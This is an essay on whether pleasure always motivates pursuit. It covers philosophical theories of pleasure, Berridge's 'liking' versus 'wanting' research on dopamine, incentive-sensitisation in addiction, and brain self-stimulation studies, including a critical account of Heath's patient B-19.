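Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, imagine a pair of twins. Amy spends a wonderful day at an amusement park. Twin Amy has exactly the same conscious experience but no disposition to try to continue any of it. If pleasure consists in such a disposition, Twin Amy's day contains no pleasure, although it felt exactly like Amy's. Pallies and Dietz find this very implausible, and so will most people. But anyone who concludes that Twin Amy is having a wonderful day must also accept that she can enjoy an experience without being disposed to continue it.

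A desire theorist can avoid this by holding that attraction always has a feel of its own. Twin Amy is then impossible, because without the attraction her day would feel different. But then all pleasures share some family of feelings, so he can no longer object to felt-quality theories on the ground that pleasures don't feel alike. The dilemma is therefore a problem for the desire theory, but it doesn't prove that an unmoving pleasure is possible. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* defends a compromise, on which pleasant experiences are those that dispose us to desire them because of how they feel. On this view, there could be a pleasure that nobody actually wants, but somebody would have to be disposed to want it.

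Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, reverses the desire theory by explaining desire in terms of pleasure. On his view, to want sunshine is to be disposed to feel pleasure when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine its absence. Desire typically moves people to act, but it doesn't have to. He discusses David Lewis's madman, who feels pain just as we do but whose pain has the opposite effect, so he keeps his hand over the flame. Smithies thinks the madman wants the pain to stop but isn't moved to stop it. If so, even a proof that every pleasure comes with a desire wouldn't show that every happy creature is moved to do something. The example assumes, though, that pain could feel the same with its effects reversed, and someone who thinks being moved to act is part of the feeling would reject that assumption.

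### How much pleasure, and how much pull?

Real cases are less clear-cut, but they show that pleasantness and motivation can at least differ in degree. Henry Sidgwick used this point against Spencer in *The Methods of Ethics* (Book II, chapter 2). He agreed that pleasures generally stimulate us to sustain or produce them, but he found that he didn't judge pleasures greater in proportion to how strongly they stimulated him. Exciting pleasures motivate us more than their pleasantness would suggest. People struggle to escape tickling, although it is hardly painful. Similarly, a woman may enjoy an hour in her garden far more than a game on her phone, yet find the game much harder to put down.

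If wanting means a pull on the will, this is a problem for Derek Parfit's version of the desire theory, on which a pleasure is greater the more its subject wants it while having it. But even if equal pleasures can differ in how strongly they pull on the will, that doesn't show that the pull can disappear. Sidgwick went on to define pleasure as a feeling that an intelligent being at least implicitly apprehends as *desirable*. A calm pleasure can meet that condition as fully as an exciting one, whatever its effect on the will.

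Calm contentment is the most likely example of a pleasure that doesn't motivate. Suppose Ruth is sitting on a bench in the evening sun after a long walk. She feels very well and wants nothing, like the traveller resting by the pool in the Buddhist example. She makes no effort to prolong her contentment, but that proves little, because nothing is threatening it. A defender of the prolonging claim will predict that she would object if someone started a leaf blower. She probably would, but she might object just as much if she had been feeling nothing in particular, because the noise itself is unpleasant.

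A fairer test would let Ruth's contentment fade gradually into a neutral state and let her stop the fading by lifting a finger. If she noticed the fading and lifted the finger, she would have had a disposition to keep the feeling. That wouldn't show where the disposition came from, since she might have a general wish to feel good, as Kauppinen suggests, or judge that contentment is worth having, as Bramble does. If she noticed and was happy to let the feeling go, it would be a good candidate for a pleasure that didn't motivate her to prolong it. Heathwood's theory could still count it as a pleasure, because the theory requires only that she favoured the feeling while she had it.

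### Pain that doesn't bother people

People with *pain asymbolia*, a rare condition that follows certain kinds of brain damage, report feeling pain that doesn't bother them. At first, they seem to have a bad feeling without the motivation to end it. If a bad feeling can leave someone unmoved, perhaps a good one can too.

The inference depends on what asymbolia patients mean by "pain" in their reports. When someone feels a burn in the left hand, they sense its location, heat and intensity, and the sensation is normally unpleasant too. Aydede (2000) cites patients on morphine and patients who have had a prefrontal lobotomy, an operation on the front of the brain, as evidence that the distress of pain can separate from its sensory side. If asymbolia is similar, these patients have the sensation without the unpleasantness. They would then have no unpleasant feeling to motivate them, so everyone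 should expect their lack of motivation. Their case would be the reverse of the stroke patient's, who felt something clearly unpleasant but couldn't say what or where it was.

Heathwood separates painful sensations from unpleasant ones, and counts a sensation as unpleasant only if its subject intrinsically wants not to be having it. His theory therefore readily allows that a lobotomised patient who no longer "minds" his pain feels pain that isn't unpleasant. Other theorists who explain unpleasantness by attitudes insist that such a patient must still dislike his pain a little. Bramble mentions these patients but doesn't rest his argument on them, which seems wise.

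"It hurts, but it doesn't bother me" could describe unpleasantness that doesn't motivate, or a sensation that has stopped feeling bad. We would need a more specific report to tell which. A patient who said that the burn felt as awful as ever, and that he didn't care at all whether it went on, would be describing the first.

There is also no obvious counterpart for pleasure. According to Aydede, pain has its own sensory system, but pleasure has none and is purely an affective reaction to other sensations. If someone loses that reaction to a piece of chocolate, only the taste remains, and nobody would call the taste a pleasure that no longer motivates. Aydede also takes the reaction itself to be motivational, so his account doesn't support the idea of a pleasure that leaves its subject unmoved.

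### What would count as a counterexample?

Someone who believes that pleasure always moves its subject can explain an apparent exception by saying that the pull was weak, that something outweighed it, that the subject would have resisted losing the state, or that the state wasn't really pleasant. Each of these replies can be legitimate. Something does outweigh the marathon runner's wish to stop. Ruth's finger would be evidence about whether she would resist, and a patient's own description of his burn is evidence about whether it feels bad.

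A problem arises when the pleasure is the only evidence for the pull, as it was with the rats that refuse salt. The problem is worse if the lack of a pull is also the only evidence against the pleasure. If Ruth lets her contentment fade, someone who holds that pleasure always motivates can say that she felt a Slight pull that never showed. If she convinces him that she felt none, he can say that she wasn't content. No behaviour or report could then count against his view, so he is telling us how he uses the word "pleasure" and no longer making a claim about Ruth.

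Heathwood doesn't go that far. Defending his theory's account of unpleasantness, he says that sensations would refute it if we would clearly classify them as unpleasant and the person having them was clearly not averse to them.

Smithies shows how a desire theorist could lose this openness. In his example, Barbara is watching a game on television that she had long hoped to see again. She wants to keep watching and knows that she is watching, but depression has left her numb and she feels no pleasure. Heathwood could reasonably answer that she wants to keep watching only in the hope of starting to enjoy it, so her desire isn't intrinsic. He might instead say that only "affective" desires produce pleasure when people believe those desires are satisfied. But Smithies warns that the theory becomes trivial if an affective desire is *by definition* one that always produces pleasure in this way.

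Felt-quality theorists can protect their view just as well. Bramble holds that the pleasant feeling comes in almost imperceptible amounts, and he says that our failure to find it by introspection is roughly what his theory predicts. He may be right, but then that failure can't count for much against him, and a theorist could just as freely attribute to people pleasures that leave them unmoved.

Both sides therefore need a sign of pleasure that isn't also a sign of wanting. An animal's facial reaction to a sweet taste is one candidate, and neuroscientists have used it to measure "liking" separately from "wanting".

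## Are pleasure and pursuit produced by the same brain systems?

On the day they are born, babies who taste sugar water relax their mouths, move their tongues rhythmically and lick their lips. When they taste something bitter, they gape, shake their heads and flail their arms. Apes, monkeys and even rats make similar faces. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste bitter quinine.

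Kent Berridge and his colleagues use these faces to measure "liking", the pleasure reaction to a reward, in a test called *taste reactivity*. In the rat version, the experimenter runs the liquid into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube, films its face from below using a mirror, and plays the film back in slow motion to count the reactions. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the liquid, so the count doesn't depend on whether the rat would work for it. This is probably the best available sign of pleasure that isn't also a sign of wanting.

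Researchers measure "wanting" by what an animal does to get a reward, such as whether it approaches, which of two rewards it chooses, how much it eats, or how long it keeps pressing a lever. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, point out that scientists had traditionally inferred pleasure from these same measures. Using the same measure for both makes it impossible to detect when an animal wants something more than it likes it.

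The technical name for "wanting" is *incentive salience*, a property the brain gives to a reward, or to a cue for the reward, that makes it attract attention and seem worth approaching. For example, if a lever slides out of the wall whenever sugar is about to arrive, many rats will go to the lever and nibble it, even though the sugar comes either way. Incentive salience differs from desire in the everyday sense, since someone who has firmly decided to give up smoking can still feel drawn to an open packet of cigarettes.

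### A small system and a large one

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release into several regions further forward, including the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that it produced pleasure. Roy Wise, the most influential proponent of this view, wrote that the brain translated dopamine signals into the experience of "yumminess". His evidence was that animals given dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stopped working for food, as though they no longer enjoyed it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls that he had mostly accepted this view and was disappointed to find that the drugs left rats' facial reactions to sugar unchanged.

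Other interventions do change these facial reactions. Morphine injected into the outer part, or shell, of the nucleus accumbens increases positive reactions to sweet tastes, as do drugs related to Valium injected into the hindbrain. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hedonic hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre each in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring ventral pallidum. Certain injuries to the ventral pallidum can also abolish "liking", so that rats gape at sugar as if it were bitter quinine.

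According to Berridge, the hotspots act together as a small and rather fragile network, while the circuitry for "wanting" is large and robust, and includes both the dopamine neurons and many of the regions they supply. The two systems overlap, since one of the hotspots lies inside the nucleus accumbens, which is also a main target of dopamine. They differ in which chemicals change them, and researchers have to establish this by altering one chemical and measuring both "liking" and "wanting".

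### Rats that react to sugar and never eat

Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with 6-hydroxydopamine, a poison that destroys dopamine neurons, and 10 control rats with a harmless solution. Rats that lose most of their dopamine can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food and starve unless someone feeds them. The experimenters fed the poisoned rats through a stomach tube and always left cereal mash and pellets in their cages. They dropped any rat that ate even a little, because they wanted to know whether "liking" would survive when "wanting" had gone completely. The published results come from the 12 rats that ate nothing for the whole 17 days.

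From the eighth day, each rat had one taste test a day, with either quinine or sugar water at one of two strengths. The poisoned rats produced as many positive reactions to sugar as the controls did, and like the controls they reacted more to the stronger solution. Their reactions to quinine were normal too.

The poisoned rats still had some dopamine. On average they had lost 90 per cent of it in the neostriatum and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, and only three had lost more than 99 per cent in both. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in "liking". But the eight rats with the worst damage to the neostriatum showed more positive reactions than the controls, an average of 5.9 compared with 3.3, even though voluntary eating had fallen to zero. If dopamine produced the pleasure of sugar, these reactions should have shown some decline.

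Berridge and Robinson also tested whether the poisoned rats' faces were only brainstem reflexes. Rats still make these faces after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem, so the poison might have cut the faces off from whatever evaluates food. They gave eight of the poisoned rats and seven controls a new sweet drink, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three such pairings, both groups reacted to the drink mainly with disgust, although one of the three most depleted rats went on reacting positively. This kind of learning needs the forebrain, so the poisoned rats' faces still reflected more than a brainstem reflex.

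An experiment on mice genetically unable to make dopamine gave a similar result. *Dopamine in the Brain*, a review, describes how experimenters gave the mice caffeine, which made them active enough to explore a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. The mice seemed to learn nothing at the time, but when the experimenters later restored their dopamine with a drug, they knew where to go. They had learned about the food without dopamine but needed dopamine to go after it.

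Berridge and Robinson conclude that the depleted rats still "like" rewards and know which ones they "like", but "simply fail to 'want'" them. On this view, a sweet taste can be as pleasant as ever, and the animal can remember where it came from, but the animal won't seek more until a further process makes the sugar, or the idea of it, attractive.

Barlassina and Hayward could reply, as they did about the rats with damage to the amygdala, that the taste still contains a push but the poison stops it from affecting action. The data don't rule this out. But if so, the push inside a pleasure can have no effect for weeks at a time, and the everyday inference from happiness to wanting more depends on the push having an effect.

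### Mice that hurry

If dopamine drives pursuit but not pleasure, more of it should increase pursuit and leave pleasure unchanged. Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, tested this in mice with a mutation that left them a tenth of the normal amount of the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears dopamine away after neurons release it. As a result, the mice had 70 per cent more dopamine in the gaps between neurons.

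The mice ran down a runway for a sweet reward. Compared with ordinary mice, the mutants left the start box sooner, paused less, resisted distractions better and went more directly to the goal. They also ate and drank more in general. But they showed no more "liking" than ordinary mice when they tasted sugar.

This result complements the experiment with depleted rats, because dopamine was increased instead of reduced and no neurons had died. It is less clear what else the extra dopamine changed, since the mutants also learned the task in fewer trials, and a mouse hurries more when it knows the way. The mutants had also lived with extra dopamine since before birth, so their brains had time to adjust to it.

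Some researchers think dopamine changes how much effort an animal will make for a reward, rather than how attractive the reward is. *Putting desire on a budget* explains that John Salamone and his colleagues found that dopamine did not affect which food animals preferred when both foods were freely available, but did affect their choice when the better food took more effort to get. In one maze, rats with reduced dopamine stopped climbing a barrier to reach a large amount of food and settled for a smaller amount they could walk to. These rats may have wanted the food as much as ever but found the barrier more off-putting.

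On both accounts, dopamine changes what the animal does to get a reward without changing how much it enjoys the reward, so which account is right doesn't matter much for whether pleasure brings pursuit. It would matter more for working out what the animal desires, because a rat that stays on its side of the barrier could still want the reward, just as someone who stays on the sofa can still want a mango.

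### The salt lever

In both experiments the animals pursued, or ignored, something that tasted good. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, asked whether a rat could come to "want" something that had never been anything but disgusting. (This is Mike Robinson. Terry Robinson was Berridge's co-author in 1998.)

The experiment went as follows:

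1. Twelve female rats learned what three levers meant. When one lever appeared, together with a sound, a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth. A second lever announced sugar, and a third announced nothing.
2. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.
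3. One night the experimenters injected drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so these rats had never been in that condition before.
4. The next day the salt lever appeared again, but no salt came.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they continued to ignore the third lever. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so they couldn't have learned that it was now pleasant. Later that day the experimenters gave them salt, and their positive reactions were 40 times more frequent than on any earlier day. When their sodium had returned to normal, they lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

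The standard account of learning from reward says that a cue has the value of what has followed it in the past. On that account the salt lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats had tried the salt again and found it good. To explain what happened instead, Robinson and Berridge use an equation from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In one form it is:

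Ṽ(sₜ) = (rₜ + log κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here Ṽ(sₜ) is how much the animal "wants" the cue now, rₜ is the cue's learned value, and κ represents the present state of the brain and body. The last term adds the value of what comes next, discounted by γ because it is further off. When the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the last term is zero and the salt lever's learned value is −2. If the lack of sodium raises log κ to 5, the lever is immediately worth +3, without any new learning. The equation doesn't explain why the salt lever gained so much value and the sugar lever gained none. For that, κ has to depend on a match between the animal's need and what the cue predicts, so the rat must remember that the lever predicts a salty taste, not just that it predicts something bad.

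So an animal can pursue something that has never given it pleasure. That is evidence against a converse of the repeating claim, that creatures seek only what has felt good before. But the experiment doesn't separate "wanting" from *present* "liking". More than 80 per cent of the rats made positive facial reactions to the lever itself, towards the end of its appearances and before any salt had arrived. Perhaps the thought of salt had become pleasant, and that pleasure drew them to the lever, much as Barlassina thinks an imagined pizza draws someone to order it. Zhang and colleagues agree that a lack of sodium raises both "liking" and "wanting" for salt.

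Dopamine's role here is also less certain than the equation might suggest. In a separate group of rats, the combination of the lever and the lack of sodium strongly activated the nucleus accumbens and the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on the appetite for salt. The paper suggests that the motivation for salt may not need dopamine there, though other motivations may need it.

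### Craving that outgrows pleasure

Addiction is the best-known application of the distinction. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed the *incentive-sensitisation* theory in 1993, and they review its record in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). Two older explanations were that addicts take drugs for pleasure and that they do so to escape the misery of withdrawal. Neither explains why people so often relapse after withdrawal has ended, sometimes years later, and neither easily explains addiction to nicotine, which gives most people little pleasure.

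The theory builds on findings that repeated bouts of drug-taking make the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive, and that this change can last for months or years after they stop. Because dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking", the drug and the things associated with it attract them more and more, while the pleasure stays the same or declines. The system responds in bursts, mostly to cues, rather than being overactive all the time. This is perhaps why flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette for most of a long flight, but start to as the plane nears its destination.

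Some of the evidence comes from Parkinson's patients with no history of addiction. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and doctors treat it with drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Berridge reports that 15 per cent or more of patients on these drugs develop compulsions such as gambling, shopping or sex, especially at high doses. The compulsions usually fade when the dose is lowered, and patients don't seem to enjoy the activities more than before. These effects are hard to explain unless the theory is at least roughly right about dopamine, although the evidence doesn't come from a controlled experiment.

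In an experiment by Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel, or another for salt water. They told her that both buttons were worthless and that they had been sampling them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. If they were right about what they felt, they were pursuing something that gave them no pleasure and that they didn't know they wanted.

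Not everyone accepts the theory. George Koob and his colleagues think that addicts mainly seek relief from distress, and that addiction involves too little dopamine activity rather than too much. Some brain scan studies have found that addicts have fewer dopamine receptors of one type, which gives this view some support. Robinson and Berridge reply that the shortage may result from heavy drug use, that other studies don't find it, and that even addicts who have it often react strongly to drug cues. Other researchers emphasise habit. Habit could also explain why addicts take drugs without pleasure, but it doesn't explain how ingeniously they find money and dealers.

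The theory explains only some drug use. Only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and Robinson and Berridge think that many heavy users take drugs for ordinary reasons, including enjoyment. Pleasure needn't disappear in addiction either, since some people with alcohol use disorder still enjoy alcohol. The theory requires only that craving can grow without a matching growth in pleasure, and the evidence for that is fairly strong.

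### Did the rats enjoy the sugar?

Infants born without most of their forebrain make the usual faces at sweet and bitter tastes. Berridge and Robinson accept that such infants almost certainly feel nothing, and say that taste reactivity measures an evaluation in the brain that may or may not be conscious, rather than the subjective experience of pleasure. The whole case for pleasure without pursuit could therefore show only that *unfelt* "liking" occurs without pursuit, which is much less interesting to someone asking about happiness.

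Joseph LeDoux, who spent years studying fear in rats, now makes the stronger claim that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that only verbal reports are good evidence of one. Berridge calls this a double standard, because nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either. He adds that people often describe their own emotions badly. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers were shown happy, angry or neutral faces too briefly to notice them. Their reported moods didn't change, but those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would have paid more for it, than those shown neutral ones. Those shown angry faces poured and drank less and would have paid less.

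The double-standard argument is a good reason not to dismiss animal feelings. But the experiment with the faces helps Berridge less than he suggests. If people can have positive reactions unconsciously, so can rats, which makes tongue movements a less reliable sign that sugar feels good to a rat.

Studies of people can provide verbal reports, the kind of evidence that LeDoux asks for. In studies cited by Berridge, drugs that block dopamine, or diets that reduce it, lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted more food, cocaine or heroin, but didn't change their ratings of how pleasurable it was. Patients with Parkinson's disease who are apathetic about most of life still give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, reaches the same conclusion about both animals and people. These findings show that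 people can report wanting a reward less while reporting that they enjoy it just as much. They can't show that felt pleasure survives when pursuit has gone entirely, because none of these people had lost as much dopamine function as the rats that starved.

### Music

However, one human experiment suggests that dopamine affects pleasure as well as motivation. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Ferreri and colleagues gave each participant three treatments in separate sessions: levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, and a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased participants' enjoyment of music and their motivation to hear it, and risperidone reduced both.

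This result is a serious difficulty for the slogan that dopamine has to do with "wanting" and not "liking". It is also hard to reconcile with Berridge's claim that levodopa doesn't raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure, unless music differs from the pleasures in those studies. A summary of the experiment by the Catalan research institution ICREA suggests that music may differ, and that dopamine may have additional roles in people, particularly in abstract activities such as listening to music. Laura Ferreri told PsyPost, in *Listening to the music you love will make your brain release more*, that the results don't mean that taking dopamine will increase anyone's musical pleasure.

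There are two ways to reconcile the findings. The first is that dopamine can add to a pleasure without being necessary for it. Berridge and Robinson said in 1998 that their rat experiments showed only that dopamine isn't *necessary* for "liking", and that it might still play an auxiliary role. The second is that part of the pleasure of music may consist in eagerly expecting what comes next, such as the chorus or the resolution of a chord. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* mentions evidence that music releases dopamine in one region during anticipation and in another during the listening itself. If anticipation is part of the pleasure, a drug that increased "wanting" would also make a song more enjoyable. Tasting sugar involves no such anticipation, so the drug need not make it more pleasant. This second explanation is speculative,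 and explaining every conflicting result this way would make the theory impossible to refute.

Newer research on music further complicates the division between pleasure and pursuit systems. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (2026), a brain-imaging study, starts from the idea that dopamine receptors have partly different functions, with D1 receptors linked more closely to brief bursts of motivation and D2 receptors to steadier dopamine activity and learning. It also mentions recent evidence that opioid receptors have a prominent role in the response to pleasurable music. That evidence makes music look more like sugar than the levodopa experiment did, though dopamine and opioids may both contribute.

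### Pleasure and pursuit in ordinary life

These experiments needed poisons, mutations and injections to separate pleasure from pursuit because the two usually go together. Hunger makes food both more enjoyable and more attractive. Morphine makes rats eat more and lick their lips more, and a lack of sodium raised "liking" and "wanting" for salt on the same day. Electrodes that make rats eat without increasing their enjoyment are an artificial exception. What an animal enjoys is a good guide to what it will pursue, provided it has an intact brain and no drug habit.

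The separation weakens the repeating claim most, though the claim still holds as a rough generalisation about healthy animals. The everyday inference depends on the good feeling being enough to produce the later motivation, and the depleted rats suggest that it isn't. They tasted sugar day after day, reacted to it normally and could still learn about tastes, but didn't cross the cage for a bowl of sweet cereal. Past pleasure contributes to later pursuit only if a second system is working, and the salt experiment suggests that this system can also produce pursuit without any past pleasure.

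Some addicts give up their jobs, their health and their families for a drug. If the incentive-sensitisation theory is right, this gives little support to the priority claim, because these addicts are putting the drug first rather than happiness, and may no longer get much pleasure from taking it.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the prolonging claim. Sugar flowed into the rats' mouths for a minute regardless of what they did, so the experiments didn't test whether they would have tried to keep it flowing. A fair test would give a depleted rat a very easy way to prolong the taste, just as Ruth could lift a finger to keep her contentment from fading. Even then, a rat that did nothing might be content to let the taste go, or it might lack the dopamine to start moving.

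## What happened when brains were stimulated directly?

The idea of a creature that will not leave the lever comes largely from experiments on rats. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, were using electrodes in rats' brains to study an area that controls sleep. One electrode missed its target. In a 1956 article that HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces in part, Olds recalls that the experimenters gave this rat a mild current whenever it went to one corner of a box, and it kept coming back. They first thought the rat was just curious, but by the second day they could steer it almost anywhere by rewarding each step in the right direction. Then they kept food from it for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms. They gave it the current halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and stopped there, never going on to the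 food.

Olds and Milner next let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a lever. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, gives the share of 30-second intervals in which each of 15 rats responded. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, responded in 75 to 92 per cent of intervals with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off. A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum, the bridge between the two halves of the brain, hardly responded either way. Two others pressed only when the current was off, as if the current were a punishment.

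Later rats pressed much faster. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported about 200 presses an hour for electrodes at the very front of the brain, about 5,000 for the rear of the hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 for part of the midbrain. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward seemed to have enough after a while. One of them pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24. Well-fed rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the current, and they endured more pain for it than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would endure for food.

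Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats access to two levers for a limited time each day, one for food and one for brain stimulation. The rats could eat only during this time, but some spent it pressing the stimulation lever, to the point of starvation.

This famous result depends partly on the time limit. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat stimulate itself around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or roughly 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. But a rat can't live for 20 days without water, so this one must have taken breaks to drink, and presumably to eat and sleep.

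### Restarting is not prolonging

Olds's apparatus cut off the current after half a second at most, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. The experiments therefore measured how often rats would restart the current, not how long they would have left it running. When other researchers let animals both start and stop the current, the animals that worked to switch it on often worked to switch it off too. Perhaps it felt good at first and bad if it continued, or perhaps it drew them to the lever without feeling good at all. Either way, the pressing is weaker evidence than it seems that pleasure makes an animal want to prolong it.

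The evidence for the repeating claim is mixed. In one experiment, Olds had hungry rats run through a maze to reach a pedal that stimulated their brains. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days. Before each of those later runs, they had received no current since the day before, so something lasting must have motivated them. But when the experimenters switched off the current for the first rat to use a lever, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. One free burst started it pressing again. Its urge to press seems to have depended on having just received stimulation.

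### How current became ecstasy

Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, explains that psychologists of the time used "reinforcement" and "reward" as synonyms, and took reward to mean pleasure. So when Olds and Milner showed that the current reinforced lever-pressing, people concluded that the rats were in bliss.

Olds also had a theoretical reason to speak of pleasure. According to the drive-reduction theory of the day, hunger or injury increases stimulation in the nervous system, and whatever reduces that stimulation is rewarding. The electrodes added stimulation, yet in an early survey of 76 sites in the brain, rats sought the current at 36 and avoided it at only 11. Olds took this as support for the older, hedonistic view that animals act to gain pleasure as well as to escape pain. The finding is a serious problem for drive-reduction theory, but it would be just as serious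 if the current attracted the rats without pleasing them. The label stuck anyway, and *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of the neuroscientist John Lilly, still describes the work as the discovery of pleasure and reward centres.

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in his novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969). Niven's wireheads have a socket in the skull and a device called a droud, which feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre. They usually die of self-neglect, which the stories explain by referring to the rat experiments. Niven tells readers that his characters feel ecstasy, but nobody could confirm that the rats did, which is why the few human cases have received so much attention.

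### Three patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in the septal area and nucleus accumbens of a young man known as B-19. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008) report in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure* that B-19 stimulated himself voraciously with a button and protested when the staff took it away. Heath wrote that the current gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)", along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. In a 1972 paper, Charles Moan and Heath said that he worked himself into an almost overwhelming euphoria.

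The work was wrong, and the same problems make its findings hard to trust. B-19 was gay, and Heath used the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual. Heath arranged for a prostitute to have sex with the patient in the laboratory while electrodes recorded his brain activity. Critics have called such experiments dubious even by the standards of their time. A man under pressure to change his sexuality could hardly consent freely, and he had an obvious reason to tell his doctors what they hoped to hear. Most of what we know about his feelings also comes from Heath's summary, and Heath wanted the treatment to work.

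Portenoy and colleagues described the second patient in 1986. Surgeons had placed an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain, and she could operate it at home. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, "neglecting personal hygiene and family commitments". She developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. In the clinic, the current made her extremely thirsty and gave her erotic sensations, often with an undercurrent of anxiety. She felt alternately hot and cold, and wanted to stimulate again.

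The third case is much gentler. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. A permanent electrode in his nucleus accumbens delivered current continuously at a level set by his doctor. As the doctor tried higher settings, the patient became extremely happy, and at the highest settings the happiness was too much for him. They settled on a lower setting. The next day he felt well, but he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a bit happier in the coming weeks. The doctor refused, and the patient accepted this.

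### Did the electrodes produce "wanting" alone?

Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that the classic electrodes caused much pleasure. They suggest that the current increased incentive salience and attached it to whatever the person perceived at the time, especially the button and the act of pressing it. The person would press the button and then "want" to press it again, without getting any pleasure from it or even clearly expecting any.

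Their animal evidence starts with the finding that many of the same electrodes also make rats eat. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat that ate when the current came on also stimulated itself at a high rate. If the current caused pleasure, it might have made the rats eat by making food taste better. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this in 1991 by watching rats' facial reactions to tastes during stimulation. The current made the rats eat voraciously, but it didn't increase their "liking" for the food.

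This shows that better-tasting food didn't cause the eating. But facial reactions to a taste measure only the pleasure of that taste. The stimulation could have given the rats a separate pleasure that didn't affect how they reacted to food, just as someone enjoying a concert doesn't necessarily find her sandwich more delicious.

For the human cases, Berridge and Kringelbach rely on the lack of reported statements of pleasure. No report quotes B-19 as exclaiming that the current felt nice. Stimulation aroused him sexually but never brought him to orgasm, and it made him want sexual acts rather than serving as a substitute for them. The woman with the thalamic electrode was also aroused without orgasm, and the description of her sessions focuses on thirst and anxiety.

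A depression study fits their suggestion well. In 2008 Schlaepfer and colleagues reported switching on electrodes in the nucleus accumbens of severely depressed patients. One man then remarked that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral and planned to go, and a woman said she would like to take up bowling again. Both described new wishes rather than new pleasures, which is roughly what we would expect if the current had made activities more attractive without making anything feel better.

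### What supports the older reading

The argument about B-19 seems to me-too-convenient in one respect: it discounts the only description of his feelings that exists.

Heath listed "feelings of pleasure" first, and he and Moan described euphoria in their paper. Heath is an unreliable witness, but if we reject his report of pleasure, we should be equally careful with his report of compulsion. The lack of an exclamation is weak evidence that the patient felt no pleasure, since the papers contain so few of the patient's own words. Sexual arousal is usually pleasant without an orgasm, so the lack of one is even weaker evidence.

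There is also some evidence from animals. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, recorded from single neurons in monkeys and found that stimulation at some rewarding sites activated neurons that also respond to the sight or taste of food when the monkey is hungry. This suggests that the current partly imitates a natural reward. But a hungry monkey both wants food and enjoys it, so these neurons could be involved in either wanting or enjoyment. The forebrain rats that slowed down after a few hours are perhaps better evidence of enjoyment, because they behaved more like animals that had enjoyed something until they'd had enough.

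Electrodes can make people feel better. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a patient with chronic phantom limb pain who got pleasurable relief from brainstem stimulation, and they allow that other electrodes may cause real pleasure. The man who asked to be a bit happier is the clearest case of someone who felt good under stimulation and then wanted more.

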